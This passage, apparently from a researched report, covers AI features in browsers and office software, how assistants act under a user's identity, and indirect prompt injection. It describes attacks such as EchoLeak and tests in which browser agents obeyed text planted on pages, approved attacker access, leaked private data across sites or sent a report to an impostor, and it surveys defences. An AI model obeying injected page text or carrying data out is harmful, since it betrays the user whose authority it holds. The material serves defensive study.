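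Firefox 148 introduced a switch called "Block AI enhancements", according to Quabeck (2026) in *Thin Line*. It blocks current and future AI features, along with the pop-ups that promote them, according to a passage from Mozilla's blog quoted by Reece (2026). Because the switch covers future features, users don't have to search the settings again after each update. They can also turn off individual features.

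In the months after the launch, about 1% of users turned off all the AI features and 3% turned off particular ones. Users were more likely to reject features that resembled generative AI, while most found translation useful, though it also relies on machine learning. Enzor-DeMeo warns against taking the low numbers as a sign of enthusiasm, and cites a Pew survey in which 59% of US adults were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The warning is reasonable because people rarely change default settings and some may never have heard of the switch, so the other 96% or so include both people who like the features and people who ignore them. Judging by these figures, a company that adds an off switch will probably lose few users of its AI features.

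Mozilla continues to add AI to Firefox as an option. Linuxiac's *Firefox Smart Window Expands in Beta With Built-In AI Assistant* (2026) reported in September that Mozilla was offering more people a separate browsing mode with page summaries, tab grouping and memories stored on the user's computer.

For some people, an option to turn AI off isn't enough. Kontos (2026), in *Where Waterfox stands on AI and LLMs*, rules out language models in Waterfox, a browser based on Firefox, because they involve sending browsing data to third parties. Kontos argues that even a model on the user's computer can be a privacy risk unless the browser's developer built it from scratch. That standard would exclude nearly every model a small browser maker could use. Kontos does not oppose all AI, and notes that the field includes decades of older techniques. A browser can only control its own features. Neither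 Waterfox nor Firefox's switch would remove the Agent Lee button from Cloudflare's dashboard, because that button is part of the site.

Microsoft responded to similar complaints by removing some of the buttons. THE Journal's *Microsoft Scales Back Copilot Integrations in Windows 11* (2026) describes months of criticism over faulty updates and unwanted AI, including consistent complaints that Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, cluttered simple programs and distracted users. In *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026), a letter from March, the head of Windows promised to cut "unnecessary Copilot entry points" and focus on uses that were "genuinely useful".

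Microsoft's *Windows quality update* (2026) reports that by May the company had begun to remove the "Ask Copilot" button from its screenshot and photo programs. In Notepad, it replaced the Copilot icon with the label "Writing Tools", which describes the button more clearly but leaves the AI function in place. Microsoft said in July that many of the improvements it had promised in March, which go well beyond Copilot, would start to reach Windows 11 users more broadly in the autumn (*Windows quality*, 2026).

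The dispute over Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel, is about money as well as clutter. On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family plans in Australia and announced that prices would rise at each customer's next renewal. The Personal plan went from A$109 to A$159 a year, and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. Microsoft said the increase reflected the value it had added over the past decade and would pay for innovations.

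A year later, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft. In *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the ACCC alleges that the company's two emails and blog post gave about 2.7 million subscribers the impression that they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but subscribers saw it only after they selected "Cancel subscription". The ACCC alleges that Microsoft hid this plan deliberately to keep more people on the more expensive one. If so, the number of Copilot subscribers is poor evidence of how many people wanted the assistant.

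According to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*, Microsoft then wrote to customers and offered them a move to the Classic plan with a refund. The ACCC is seeking penalties and compensation for customers, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. The case concerns what Microsoft told its customers, so a company could still add an assistant to a product and raise the price if it made the alternatives clear.

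Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a similar investigation on 27 July 2026. Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans* reports that existing subscribers automatically received Copilot from January 2025, at no extra cost until their subscription period ended. Microsoft then moved them to a more expensive plan by default. The CMA's case page, *Microsoft* (2026), says the regulator has made no finding and will give an update by the end of the year.

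Both consumer cases concern plans for home use. For business customers, the CMA is separately investigating whether to give Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose special rules on the company's conduct. Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business* notes that the investigation covers the Copilot features in Microsoft's office programs. The decision is due by February 2027.

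## Under whose identity does the assistant act?

When the assistant tries to restore the shop's old route, the dashboard's server must check who is acting (authentication) and whether that party may edit routes (authorisation) before it accepts the change. Most websites treat any action in a logged-in browser as coming from the person who logged in. With a browser assistant, the action may come from the assistant instead, and the server often cannot distinguish the two.

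### How a logged-in session works

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use to communicate, treats each request as a separate event. A server that has just checked a password has no built-in way to recognise the same browser a second later, so sites add one:

1. The administrator types a password and perhaps a code from a phone.
2. The server checks them, generates a long random number, saves it with the administrator's account name and sends it to the browser in a cookie.
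3. The browser stores the cookie and attaches it to every later request to that site.
4. The server looks up the number, finds the administrator's account and checks what that account may do.

If a browser assistant clicks "Restore route", the browser sends the same request as it would after a human click, with the same session cookie. The assistant therefore needs no login of its own and doesn't have to read the cookie, which sites usually hide from scripts in the page. The login code from the administrator's phone doesn't stop the assistant either, because the administrator entered it before the assistant started work.

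The assistant loses this access when the administrator logs out or the session expires. Some sites require the password again before a sensitive change, such as adding a new bank account. Otherwise, the assistant can do nearly anything the administrator could do in the same browser.

An in-product assistant usually sends its requests from the software company's servers. The company knows which user is asking because the chat message arrives with the session cookie. The developers still have to choose which credential the assistant will use to fetch data and make changes.

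### Impersonation and delegation

If the assistant uses the administrator's credential, it impersonates the administrator. The dashboard applies the administrator's permissions and attributes every action to the administrator. All browser assistants that work through the user's session impersonate the user by default.

A developer could instead give the assistant its own account, often with one API key for all its users. But if that key can edit routes, a trainee who is only allowed to view the dashboard can get a route edited by asking the assistant. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites industry figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run AI agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat them as having independent identities. Those figures cover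 every kind of business agent, so the shares for dashboard assistants could be quite different.

Under delegation, the assistant has a credential that names both it and the user and can give it narrower rights than the user has. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) argues that delegation should replace impersonation. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops widely used login standards.

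OAuth, the standard that lets someone connect a calendar app to an email account, for example, already provides much of what is needed to let software act for a user. The email service shows its own login page and lists the permissions the app would get. If the user agrees, the service issues the app a token, a digital credential with limited rights, and the app never receives the password.

An extension to OAuth called token exchange (RFC 8693) can put both names in the token. The assistant's software sends an authorisation server two credentials, one for the user and one for the assistant, along with the permissions it wants. The server checks both credentials, decides what to allow and returns a new token. For the shop's repair, the token might contain this:

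```
{
  "iss": "https://login.dashboard.example",
  "aud": "https://api.dashboard.example",
  "sub": "administrator@shop.example",
  "act": { "sub": "dashboard-assistant" },
  "scope": "errors:read routes:write",
  "exp": 1796472900
}
```

The "sub" (subject) field identifies the user, "act" (actor) identifies the assistant, and "scope" lists the permissions. The "iss" field identifies the server that issued the token, "aud" identifies the service that should accept it, and "exp" gives the time it expires, here 12:15 UTC on 5 December 2026. The authorisation server signs the token, so if the assistant's software adds a permission, the signature no longer matches and the dashboard rejects the token.

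The "act" field is optional, so the same exchange can return a token that names only the administrator, which amounts to impersonation. A company that advertises support for token exchange may still be unable to tell whether a user or its assistant took an action.

### How much authority to delegate

A token with both names can still carry too many rights. A good rule is to allow the assistant an action only if the user may take it, the assistant's grant allows it and the task needs it.

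Suppose the shop's administrator has three permissions. `errors:read` allows reading error counts, `routes:write` allows changing routes, and `customers:export` allows downloading the customer list. The shop has granted its assistant the first two.

| Permission | Administrator has it | Assistant's grant includes it | "Why is this failing?" needs it | "Fix it" needs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `errors:read` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
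| `routes:write` | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| `customers:export` | Yes | No | No | No |

If the administrator asks only "Why is this failing?", the assistant gets `errors:read`. If the administrator then says "Fix it", the assistant also gets `routes:write` once the fault turns out to be in a route. The assistant can't export the customer list in either case, although the administrator could do so by hand. If the trainee, who has only `errors:read`, types the same two sentences, the assistant can explain the fault but can't repair it.

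*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, comes close to this rule. It defines a grant as part of the user's authority that the user passes to an agent under stated conditions, within limits set by the organisation. Those limits matter at work because the administrator's authority over the shop's systems comes from the shop. If the shop bans automated route changes during its Christmas sale, the administrator can't lift the ban by telling the assistant to go ahead.

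The needs of the task are the hardest of the three sets to determine. The shop can write down the other two in advance, but nobody knew the repair would involve a route until the assistant had looked at the errors. There may also be several ways to reach the same goal. The assistant could restore the old route or send customers to a backup checkout run by another company. The second plan would disclose their orders to that company, so permission for one plan doesn't imply permission for the other.

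Zhou and Zhang describe several attempts to deal with this. MiniScope selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan, while Progent checks each tool call against a policy and requires approval before the policy can expand. South suggests that the user approve a goal in plain language. An AI system would then translate the goal into precise permissions for ordinary code to enforce. The translation could be wrong, but the code would still limit the assistant to a fixed list of permissions if the model later misread the request.

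For the shop, a sensible version would start with a token for `errors:read` and request `routes:write` only after the diagnosis, and only for the one route involved. Rights the assistant doesn't need are a risk because it might misunderstand the administrator or obey an instruction that someone has hidden in a page.

### Agent Lee's keys

Agent Lee's model writes scripts that make requests to Cloudflare's systems, and those requests need a key. Anything in the model's context window can end up in an answer or a stored conversation, so the key could leak under the simplest design, which is to put it in the window for the model to copy into each script.

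Czajkowski and colleagues describe a design that keeps the key away from the model. Each script goes to a proxy, a program on Cloudflare's servers that sits between the model and the systems it accesses. The proxy inspects the HTTP request's method, which indicates the kind of operation, and its body to decide whether the script reads data or changes something. It forwards reads immediately and holds changes until the user approves them. The proxy adds the key only when it sends the request on, so the key is never in the generated code.

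The proxy attaches the key to requests, so a user can't get the model to reveal it and a faulty script can't print it. The proxy does less to prevent misuse of the key. If the model picks the wrong route and the administrator approves the change without noticing, the proxy will attach a valid key to a harmful request.

Zhou and Zhang call this approach credential separation and describe a stricter form, SUDP. The user approves a standardised description of one operation, and the program that holds the credentials carries out only an operation that matches the description. For example, approval to restore the checkout route couldn't authorise a change to the login route.

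According to Cloudflare, each Agent Lee session also covers only the account that the user has logged in to, and the assistant can't read data from any other account. A freelancer who looks after two shops can't accidentally change the second shop's routes while asking about the first, but the assistant also can't compare the two shops.

The read-only option narrows the grant further. In the shop's table, it would remove `routes:write` but leave `errors:read`, so the assistant could still diagnose the fault. This control is coarse, since Cloudflare's documentation describes no setting that would allow changes to routes but not to DNS records. The documentation also describes the boundary by account and does not cover how Agent Lee treats colleagues with different roles in the same account.

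### What the user's permissions don't solve

If the assistant never has more rights than the person asking, the trainee can't use it to get around the dashboard's restrictions. The company doesn't need a second set of rules for who may see what, and an employee who loses access to the dashboard also loses access to it through the assistant. This is much better than a shared key, but it depends on the existing permissions being right.

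File permissions are often broader than they should be, which matters when an assistant can search everything the user can open. The best-known example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a company's documents, email and chats but shows users only material they already have permission to open. If someone once saved a salary spreadsheet in a folder open to all staff, it may have gone unnoticed for years because nobody had a reason to look there. An employee who asks Copilot what the warehouse staff earn may now get an answer from that spreadsheet.

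Every permission check in this example works as designed. The file was safe only because it was hard to find, and good search removes that protection. The intersection rule doesn't help much, since the employee formally has access and the question needs salary data. Someone has to correct the folder's permissions. Microsoft offers administrators tools to find overshared files and to limit which sites Copilot can search, but a company with many years of old folders may have a lot to correct.

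A related problem arises when several people read the answer. If the administrator asks about the checkout in a chat channel for the whole team, the trainee will see the reply. South recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will receive its output, and notes that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by people with different permissions. The assistant could use only data that everyone in the channel is allowed to see, but then adding one trainee would make it less useful to everybody else.

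Inherited permissions also make the audit log unreliable as a record of who did what and when. Suppose the colleague's 11:52 edit was harmless and they want to know who undid it. If the assistant impersonated the administrator, the log contains only the administrator's name, so nobody can tell from it whether the administrator made a considered decision or the assistant guessed. South describes such records as a "black hole for accountability" and recommends delegated credentials partly because the service can then log both names.

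To understand why the assistant changed the route, the colleague would need more than the two names. They would also need the administrator's request, the tool calls and their results, and the model version. But South warns that the same records that make agents accountable could let companies track a user's behaviour from one service to the next.

### Standards for assistant identity

Identity is easier to manage when the assistant is built into a single dashboard. South finds that existing OAuth standards work well when one organisation controls both the agent and the services it uses, and the user is present while it works. They work less well when the agent crosses between organisations, keeps working for hours after the user has left, or passes part of the job to another agent.

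Suppose the shop's assistant asks another company's agent to analyse the errors, and that agent uses a third one to draw a chart. Each should receive fewer rights than the one before, and the dashboard should be able to trace the request back to the administrator. With token exchange, an agent must request each narrower token from the authorisation server, which adds delay but keeps control in one place. Other token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder produce a narrower token without contacting the server. That is faster, but if the administrator withdraws permission, there may be no quick way to cancel the tokens agents have already passed on. South therefore suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. A token good for one route change can't do much damage even if the cancellation arrives late.

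Otsuka and colleagues are more pessimistic. They assessed ten standards and guidance documents and found that none covers the whole life of an agent's identity. In their view, OAuth handles a single handover of permission well but not a chain of them, and SAML, an older standard for company logins, fails for agents because it assumes that a person is using a browser. SPIFFE, which gives each running program a short-lived certificate, is ready for use, but it identifies the program and doesn't determine what it may do.

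They conclude that identity systems for agents need to be designed from first principles. That seems too strong for a dashboard assistant, which mostly needs a single handover of authority from the administrator, and they say OAuth already handles that. But they are right about a more basic limit. A credential can establish which program is acting, but it can't guarantee how that program will behave, because the same model can respond differently to the same input.

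Zhou and Zhang add that checks on identity and actions have to work with controls on where data goes. Permission to read a customer's record isn't permission to send it to an outside service, but an assistant that has read the record could include it in its next request. A token limited to `errors:read` and `routes:write` can't prevent a leak of customer details that appear in an error message.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. By April, according to Otsuka and colleagues, NIST's cybersecurity centre had also published a concept paper on agent identity that listed five focus areas but gave no implementation guidance. Developers could use it to see which questions NIST considered important, but not to design a product.

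Browser assistants need a different mechanism because they operate the page and so bypass API controls. One proposal, Web Bot Auth, has the agent's software cryptographically sign its web requests so that a site can verify which company's agent is visiting. South compares this to a passport. The signature doesn't establish which user sent the agent or what that user allowed it to do.

*Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a prototype website where the user chooses what each agent may access. The user asks a separate authorisation service to create a temporary key for the agent, which the agent collects from that service. When the agent logs in, the site displays a random 32-digit number, and the agent combines it with the key to compute a code. The site gets the same key from the authorisation service, repeats the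 calculation and admits the agent if the codes match. The agent thus proves that it has the key without sending it to the site. The site then rejects any request outside the limits the user chose.

The key's lifetime depends on how far the user trusts the agent. In the paper's example, a highly trusted agent can work for two hours after it first uses the key, while a low-trust agent gets five minutes. The design gives the user much finer control than a shared browser session. But each site has to implement it, and a site that can recognise an assistant can also block it.

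### Does the site have to agree?

The user's consent may not be enough to let an assistant act in their account if the site objects. The main legal test so far is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and of refusing to stop when asked.

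In March 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily barred Perplexity from using its agents to access Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures had used Facebook accounts with their owners' permission, and the appeals court held that their permission wasn't enough once Facebook had told the company to stop. Chesney applied the same reasoning to Amazon, which had also told Perplexity to stop.

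Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, suspended the injunction while it considered the case. Perplexity argued that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It also accused Amazon of trying to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising. Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, were among those that supported Perplexity in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

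On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Its decision depended on how the requests reached Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for operating the page. The user's browser then communicates with Amazon. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. The judges concluded that it was the user who had accessed Amazon's computers, with the help of a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either anti-hacking law.

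The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an AI agent. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak because it was mostly claims that the assistant might not choose the best product or price, and they weren't convinced by its security concerns.

The ruling covers only two anti-hacking laws at a preliminary stage of the case, and the court left open claims under contract or tort law (the law of civil wrongs). A court could rule differently on an assistant that has more autonomy or whose maker's servers contact the site directly. A company that runs the browser on its own computers and logs in there for the user can't safely assume that the ruling protects it. According to a footnote in the opinion, reported in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the outcome doesn't affect Amazon's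 ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint of 21 September in which Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. That weekend, Amazon had begun to block Muse, Meta's personal assistant, with a message that unauthorised AI agents violate the conditions its customers have accepted.

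In arguing for site consent, Amazon says an outside shopping service should operate openly and respect a seller's decision not to take part. It compares Muse to food delivery apps, which it says have the same obligation to restaurants. It also complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant can't see passwords because they go into secure storage, from which it can use them without reading them. Both descriptions could be true, because a proxy can keep a password from the model while the company that runs the proxy still holds it. Agent Lee's proxy also keeps its keys from the model, but those keys open Cloudflare's own systems, whereas Meta would be holding passwords to other companies' systems.

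The argument for user consent is that people can already choose their own browser, and that a site shouldn't be able to forbid a tool because it weakens the site's advertising. The appeals court was also concerned about consumer choice. The legal scholar Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, warns that if sites put up more contractual barriers, people could incur serious liability because they hadn't checked whether they were allowed to visit. But Goldman accepts that server operators need some power to refuse access, at least to fend off attacks, though he expects them to claim more than they need.

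Amazon has a stronger case for requiring assistants to identify themselves than for a right to block them. If a site knows an assistant is acting, it can log the activity accurately, grant the assistant narrower rights and investigate fraud, and the user loses little. A right to block also lets a large shop exclude assistants that would send its customers to a cheaper competitor. In practice, disclosure and blocking are hard to separate, because an assistant that identifies itself is easy to block. Its maker therefore has a reason to keep it indistinguishable from the user, a problem delegation was supposed to end.

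## What happens when text on a page gives the assistant orders?

A site that can't distinguish the assistant's requests from the user's will carry out whatever the assistant requests, even if the instruction came from a stranger. Suppose the shop's dashboard records each failed checkout, including whatever the customer typed in the delivery notes box. Anyone on the internet can type in that box. If somebody enters text that looks like an instruction, the administrator's assistant will read it while investigating the errors, and may follow it.

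Engineers call it indirect prompt injection when an assistant reads a page, file or message as data but obeys text in it as an instruction. The attacker never uses the chat panel and doesn't need a password, because the assistant is already working with the administrator's access.

### The confused deputy

The weakness is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a system directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

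The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file. A rule against the billing file's name wouldn't have been enough, because the directory contained other sensitive files. Hardy's remedy was to combine a file's name and the right to use it in a single item, called a capability. A customer would then have needed a capability for the billing file to direct output to it.

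An assistant in a dashboard has the user's authority and reads text from everyone who can write on the page. It is harder to protect than the compiler, which received the file name separately from its own code. Google's engineers point out in Chrome for Developers (2026) that a language model processes instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens. Software can mark where a web page begins and ends, and training can make the model less likely to obey the text in between, but nothing forces the model to treat that text as data.

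### From one site to another

Browsers normally keep sites apart with the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one origin from reading a page from another. A page's origin is its protocol (such as https), host name and port number. If the administrator has a malicious site open in one tab and a bank in the next, the malicious site's scripts can't read the balance. But a browser assistant can read the bank's page, keep the balance in its context window and type it into a form on the other site.

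In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with built-in or added assistants in January and February 2026. They carried out a full data theft in ChatGPT Atlas, which has since been retired. Their test page embedded a second site, and when the user asked for a summary, the assistant passed the second site's content to the test page. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the conditions for the same attack, though the researchers didn't complete it there. This version of the attack works only if the sensitive site lets other sites embed it. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their assistants less access to pages, which made the assistants safer but less useful.

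An attacker doesn't always need an embedded page. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had assistants complete a task involving private data on one imitation site, such as a bank or a pharmacy, and then an unrelated task on another site that contained an injection. ChatGPT Atlas, running GPT-5.5, copied the private data to the second site in 99 of 150 runs. It did so in 29 of 30 runs when the second site was an online form and 12 of 30 when it was a GitHub page. When the researchers removed the injections, they saw no leaks between separate pages.

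An assistant can also give away access that lasts after the conversation ends. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) asked browser agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 to summarise a page on a mock website where the user was logged in. A two-sentence note on the page presented an outside program's request for access to the account as part of the work. In all 53 runs, the agent followed the link to the request and approved it. The note didn't tell the model to ignore its task, so a filter that looks for such commands would have had little to find.

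Hossen relates this to Hardy's compiler. The session supplied the authority, the page determined what to approve, and the server did not check that the two belonged together. The setup favoured the attacker because, unlike some real sites, the server never asked for the password again.

### Whose instructions should count

Model developers have published rules for which text their models should obey. The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks OpenAI's mandatory rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool results, quoted text and images have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some. Under these rules, the delivery notes are only information about an order. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the rules.

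Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) contains a similar rule. It lists three kinds of "principals" whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operator that builds a product with Claude, and the user. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude shouldn't follow them directly, but it should take into account that they are there. For example, if a notice on the dashboard warned against changing routes during the Christmas sale, a good assistant wouldn't treat it as an order but would mention it before making the change.

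Under these rules, the dashboard company's authority depends on where its text appears. If the company builds its own assistant, it writes the system prompt, and its instructions normally take precedence over the user's. If the administrator uses a browser assistant instead, the company's text is page content and has no authority.

The company and the user may also want different things. The company might tell its assistant to discuss only its own products, or to blame customers' settings for an outage on its own network. Anthropic wants Claude to side with the operator in a genuine conflict unless, for example, that would mean deceiving users or withholding information in ways that damage their interests. An assistant that followed these rules could decline to compare the dashboard with a competitor's, though it should tell the administrator that it can't help with that. It shouldn't tell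 the administrator to repair a working route when the fault is in the company's network.

OpenAI gives developers broad latitude and expects those who restrict their users too much to lose business in an open market. That argument is weaker for an assistant inside a dashboard, because the shop can't easily move its servers to another company if the assistant is unhelpful, and the administrator usually can't see what the company has told the assistant in the system prompt.

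Neither set of rules fully resolves cases where the user tells the assistant to follow a page. In another of Hossen's tests, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks listed in a guide. One entry, written by the attacker, gave an outside address to receive the account's future billing events. The agent registered it in all 20 runs. The user had asked for the setup work but hadn't chosen that address, so the agent needed to distinguish permission for a kind of action from permission for its details.

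### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A flaw called EchoLeak showed that these attacks could work on a widely used office assistant. Researchers at Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and it became public that June. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain that an outsider could steal data from a victim's Copilot session by sending a single email, without the victim clicking on anything. The email's text evaded Microsoft's filter for injections. The software then automatically sent the data out in a request through a Microsoft service that the security rules allowed.

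Microsoft rated the flaw "critical", according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. *EchoLeak* (2025) recounts that Microsoft fixed the flaw before the details came out, and that analyses at the time found no sign of its use against real victims. The case is evidence that the attack was possible, but not that customers lost data.

Copilot didn't need permission to change anything for this attack to work, and its permission checks didn't prevent the leak because the victim was allowed to open the files. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, attributes such leaks to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. An assistant that only answers questions can have all three, so a read-only setting would stop a hijacked assistant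 from changing the shop's routes but wouldn't by itself stop it from leaking customers' addresses.

### How often the attacks succeed

Success rates measured in 2026 range from under 1% to 100%, largely because researchers count different things and give the attacker different advantages.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which people tried to hijack various AI agents, not only browser assistants. They succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of about 19,600 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its visible reply also met other criteria, such as concealing the attack. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. An action such as sending out a customer list can harm the user even if the agent doesn't conceal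 it.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026), an October benchmark, measured how much an attacker gains from practice. The researchers tested seven models on 1,024 web tasks, first with a fixed injection for each task and then with up to 64 attempts, revising the text after each failure. The fixed injections worked on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. With revision, the success rate rose to between 31% and 95%. These are the rounded results for four of the models:

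| Model | Fixed injection | After revision, all tasks | After revision, attacks on the answer | After revision, attacks that change something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 93% | 97% | 84% |

Of these four, GPT-5.5 had the lowest attack success rate with fixed text, but attacks still succeeded on about two-thirds of tasks after the text was revised, so a low score against a list of known attacks is poor evidence of safety. The figures for revised text are closer to the risk from a determined attacker, who can buy the same assistant and practise on it. They overstate the risk for most ordinary browsing, where nobody has tuned the text to the user's assistant. They may also be out of date for ChatGPT, whose Chat mode now runs on GPT-6.

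Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were much better at resisting attacks that tried to change something than attacks that tried to corrupt the answer. A corrupted answer can still do damage, because the user may act on it. Hossen ran some of the tests with a server safeguard that blocked the unauthorised approval. In 49 of 53 such runs, the agent's final answer listed the approval as a next step for the user. An administrator who followed that advice would have granted the access personally.

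Injections also seem to be rare on the open web. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) cites a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found 15,300 injections, roughly one for every 78,000 addresses. But someone who wants this shop's data can put an injection in its checkout form or in an email to the shop, and a crawl of public pages wouldn't find either.

### Training the model to resist

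Developers train their models to recognise injections and often add classifiers, separate programs that look for suspicious text or actions. The large differences between models suggest that some developers are much better at this than others. Seip and colleagues tried ten attacks they considered hard on Anthropic's models, with the company's default classifiers in place. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two, both emails from an address resembling a colleague's, and sent a sales report to the impostor.

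Ten tasks are too few to establish that Opus 5 is safe. If such attacks succeeded against a model a quarter of the time, all ten would still fail about 6% of the time. Google's engineers consider it impossible to guarantee safety within a language model itself, because its outputs are probabilistic.

A developer can also put a warning in the prompt. Hossen used a detailed one, telling Claude Haiku 4.5 that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval. The agent still approved the attacker's request in 7 of 10 runs. The warning also seems to have interfered with some legitimate work. In a separate test of approvals that the user had requested, the agent completed 9 of 10 with the warning and 10 of 10 without it.

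### Labelling untrusted text

The site's developers often know which text came from outsiders. In WebMCP, they can attach a marker called `untrustedContentHint` to a tool that returns user-generated or external content. The shop's developers could put it on the dashboard tool that fetches failed checkouts, so that the assistant receives the delivery notes with a warning.

The label helps only if the assistant's software acts on it. In one version of Hossen's experiments, the page's code marked the attacker's note as untrusted, and the addresses and wording also made each party's role clearer. Without a warning in the prompt, these cues made no difference, and the agent approved the request in all 10 runs. With the warning, it approved the request in 1 of 10 runs on these pages and 7 of 10 on the unlabelled pages. The pages differed in several ways, so the untrusted mark may not have caused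 the improvement. A malicious site can also leave the label off its own tools.

### Keeping sites apart

If an assistant can't carry data between sites, a malicious page can steal much less. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to assistants, and Wang and colleagues built a version for BrowserOS, an open-source browser. Their software labels everything the assistant reads with its source site and keeps the label when the model rewrites the text. The software asks the user before the assistant enters data from one site into another.

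This eliminated unauthorised transfers in the researchers' tests. It added 2% to 6% to running time and didn't significantly change the number of tasks the assistant completed. However, they don't count a transfer that the user approves as a violation, so the result doesn't show how often a hurried user would approve a bad one.

WebMCP has a narrower control, which limits who may call a tool but not what its results contain. By default, other websites can't use a page's tools, but a developer can open a tool to a list of named sites.

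Separating sites also doesn't stop an attack that stays within one site. Text in the shop's delivery notes might lead the assistant to change a route in the same dashboard, without any data crossing between sites. Narrow, delegated rights help here because they limit what a hijacked assistant can change.

Hossen's safeguard goes further and has the server compare each request with the user's task. Before the agent starts, the server receives a list of exactly what the task authorises, such as access for one named program to one named account. A request to summarise a page authorises no access. The agent still sent the attacker's request in all 70 attack runs, but the server rejected it every time. The server accepted the request in all 73 runs where the user had named the action. This is close to Hardy's capability, since the right to act applies only to an object the user has chosen.

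The perfect score depends on the server having a correct list. In the tests, either simple code extracted the list from tasks with a fixed wording or the researcher supplied it. An instruction like "Fix it" doesn't specify a route, so a real dashboard would need another way to establish what the administrator had authorised. The server would also have to know that an assistant was acting, and a browser assistant working through the user's session doesn't normally disclose this.

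### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Some researchers go further and keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Seip and colleagues' design, published in October 2026, does this for assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen:

1. Software covers the whole screenshot, then uncovers the parts that outsiders can't write, such as menus and buttons. It identifies them with rules based on the accessibility tree.
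2. A planning model sees this partly covered picture and decides what to do. The software blocks clicks and typing in the covered areas.
3. A second model sees the whole screen but can't act. The planner can ask it for a particular type of value, such as an email address, but receives only a placeholder.
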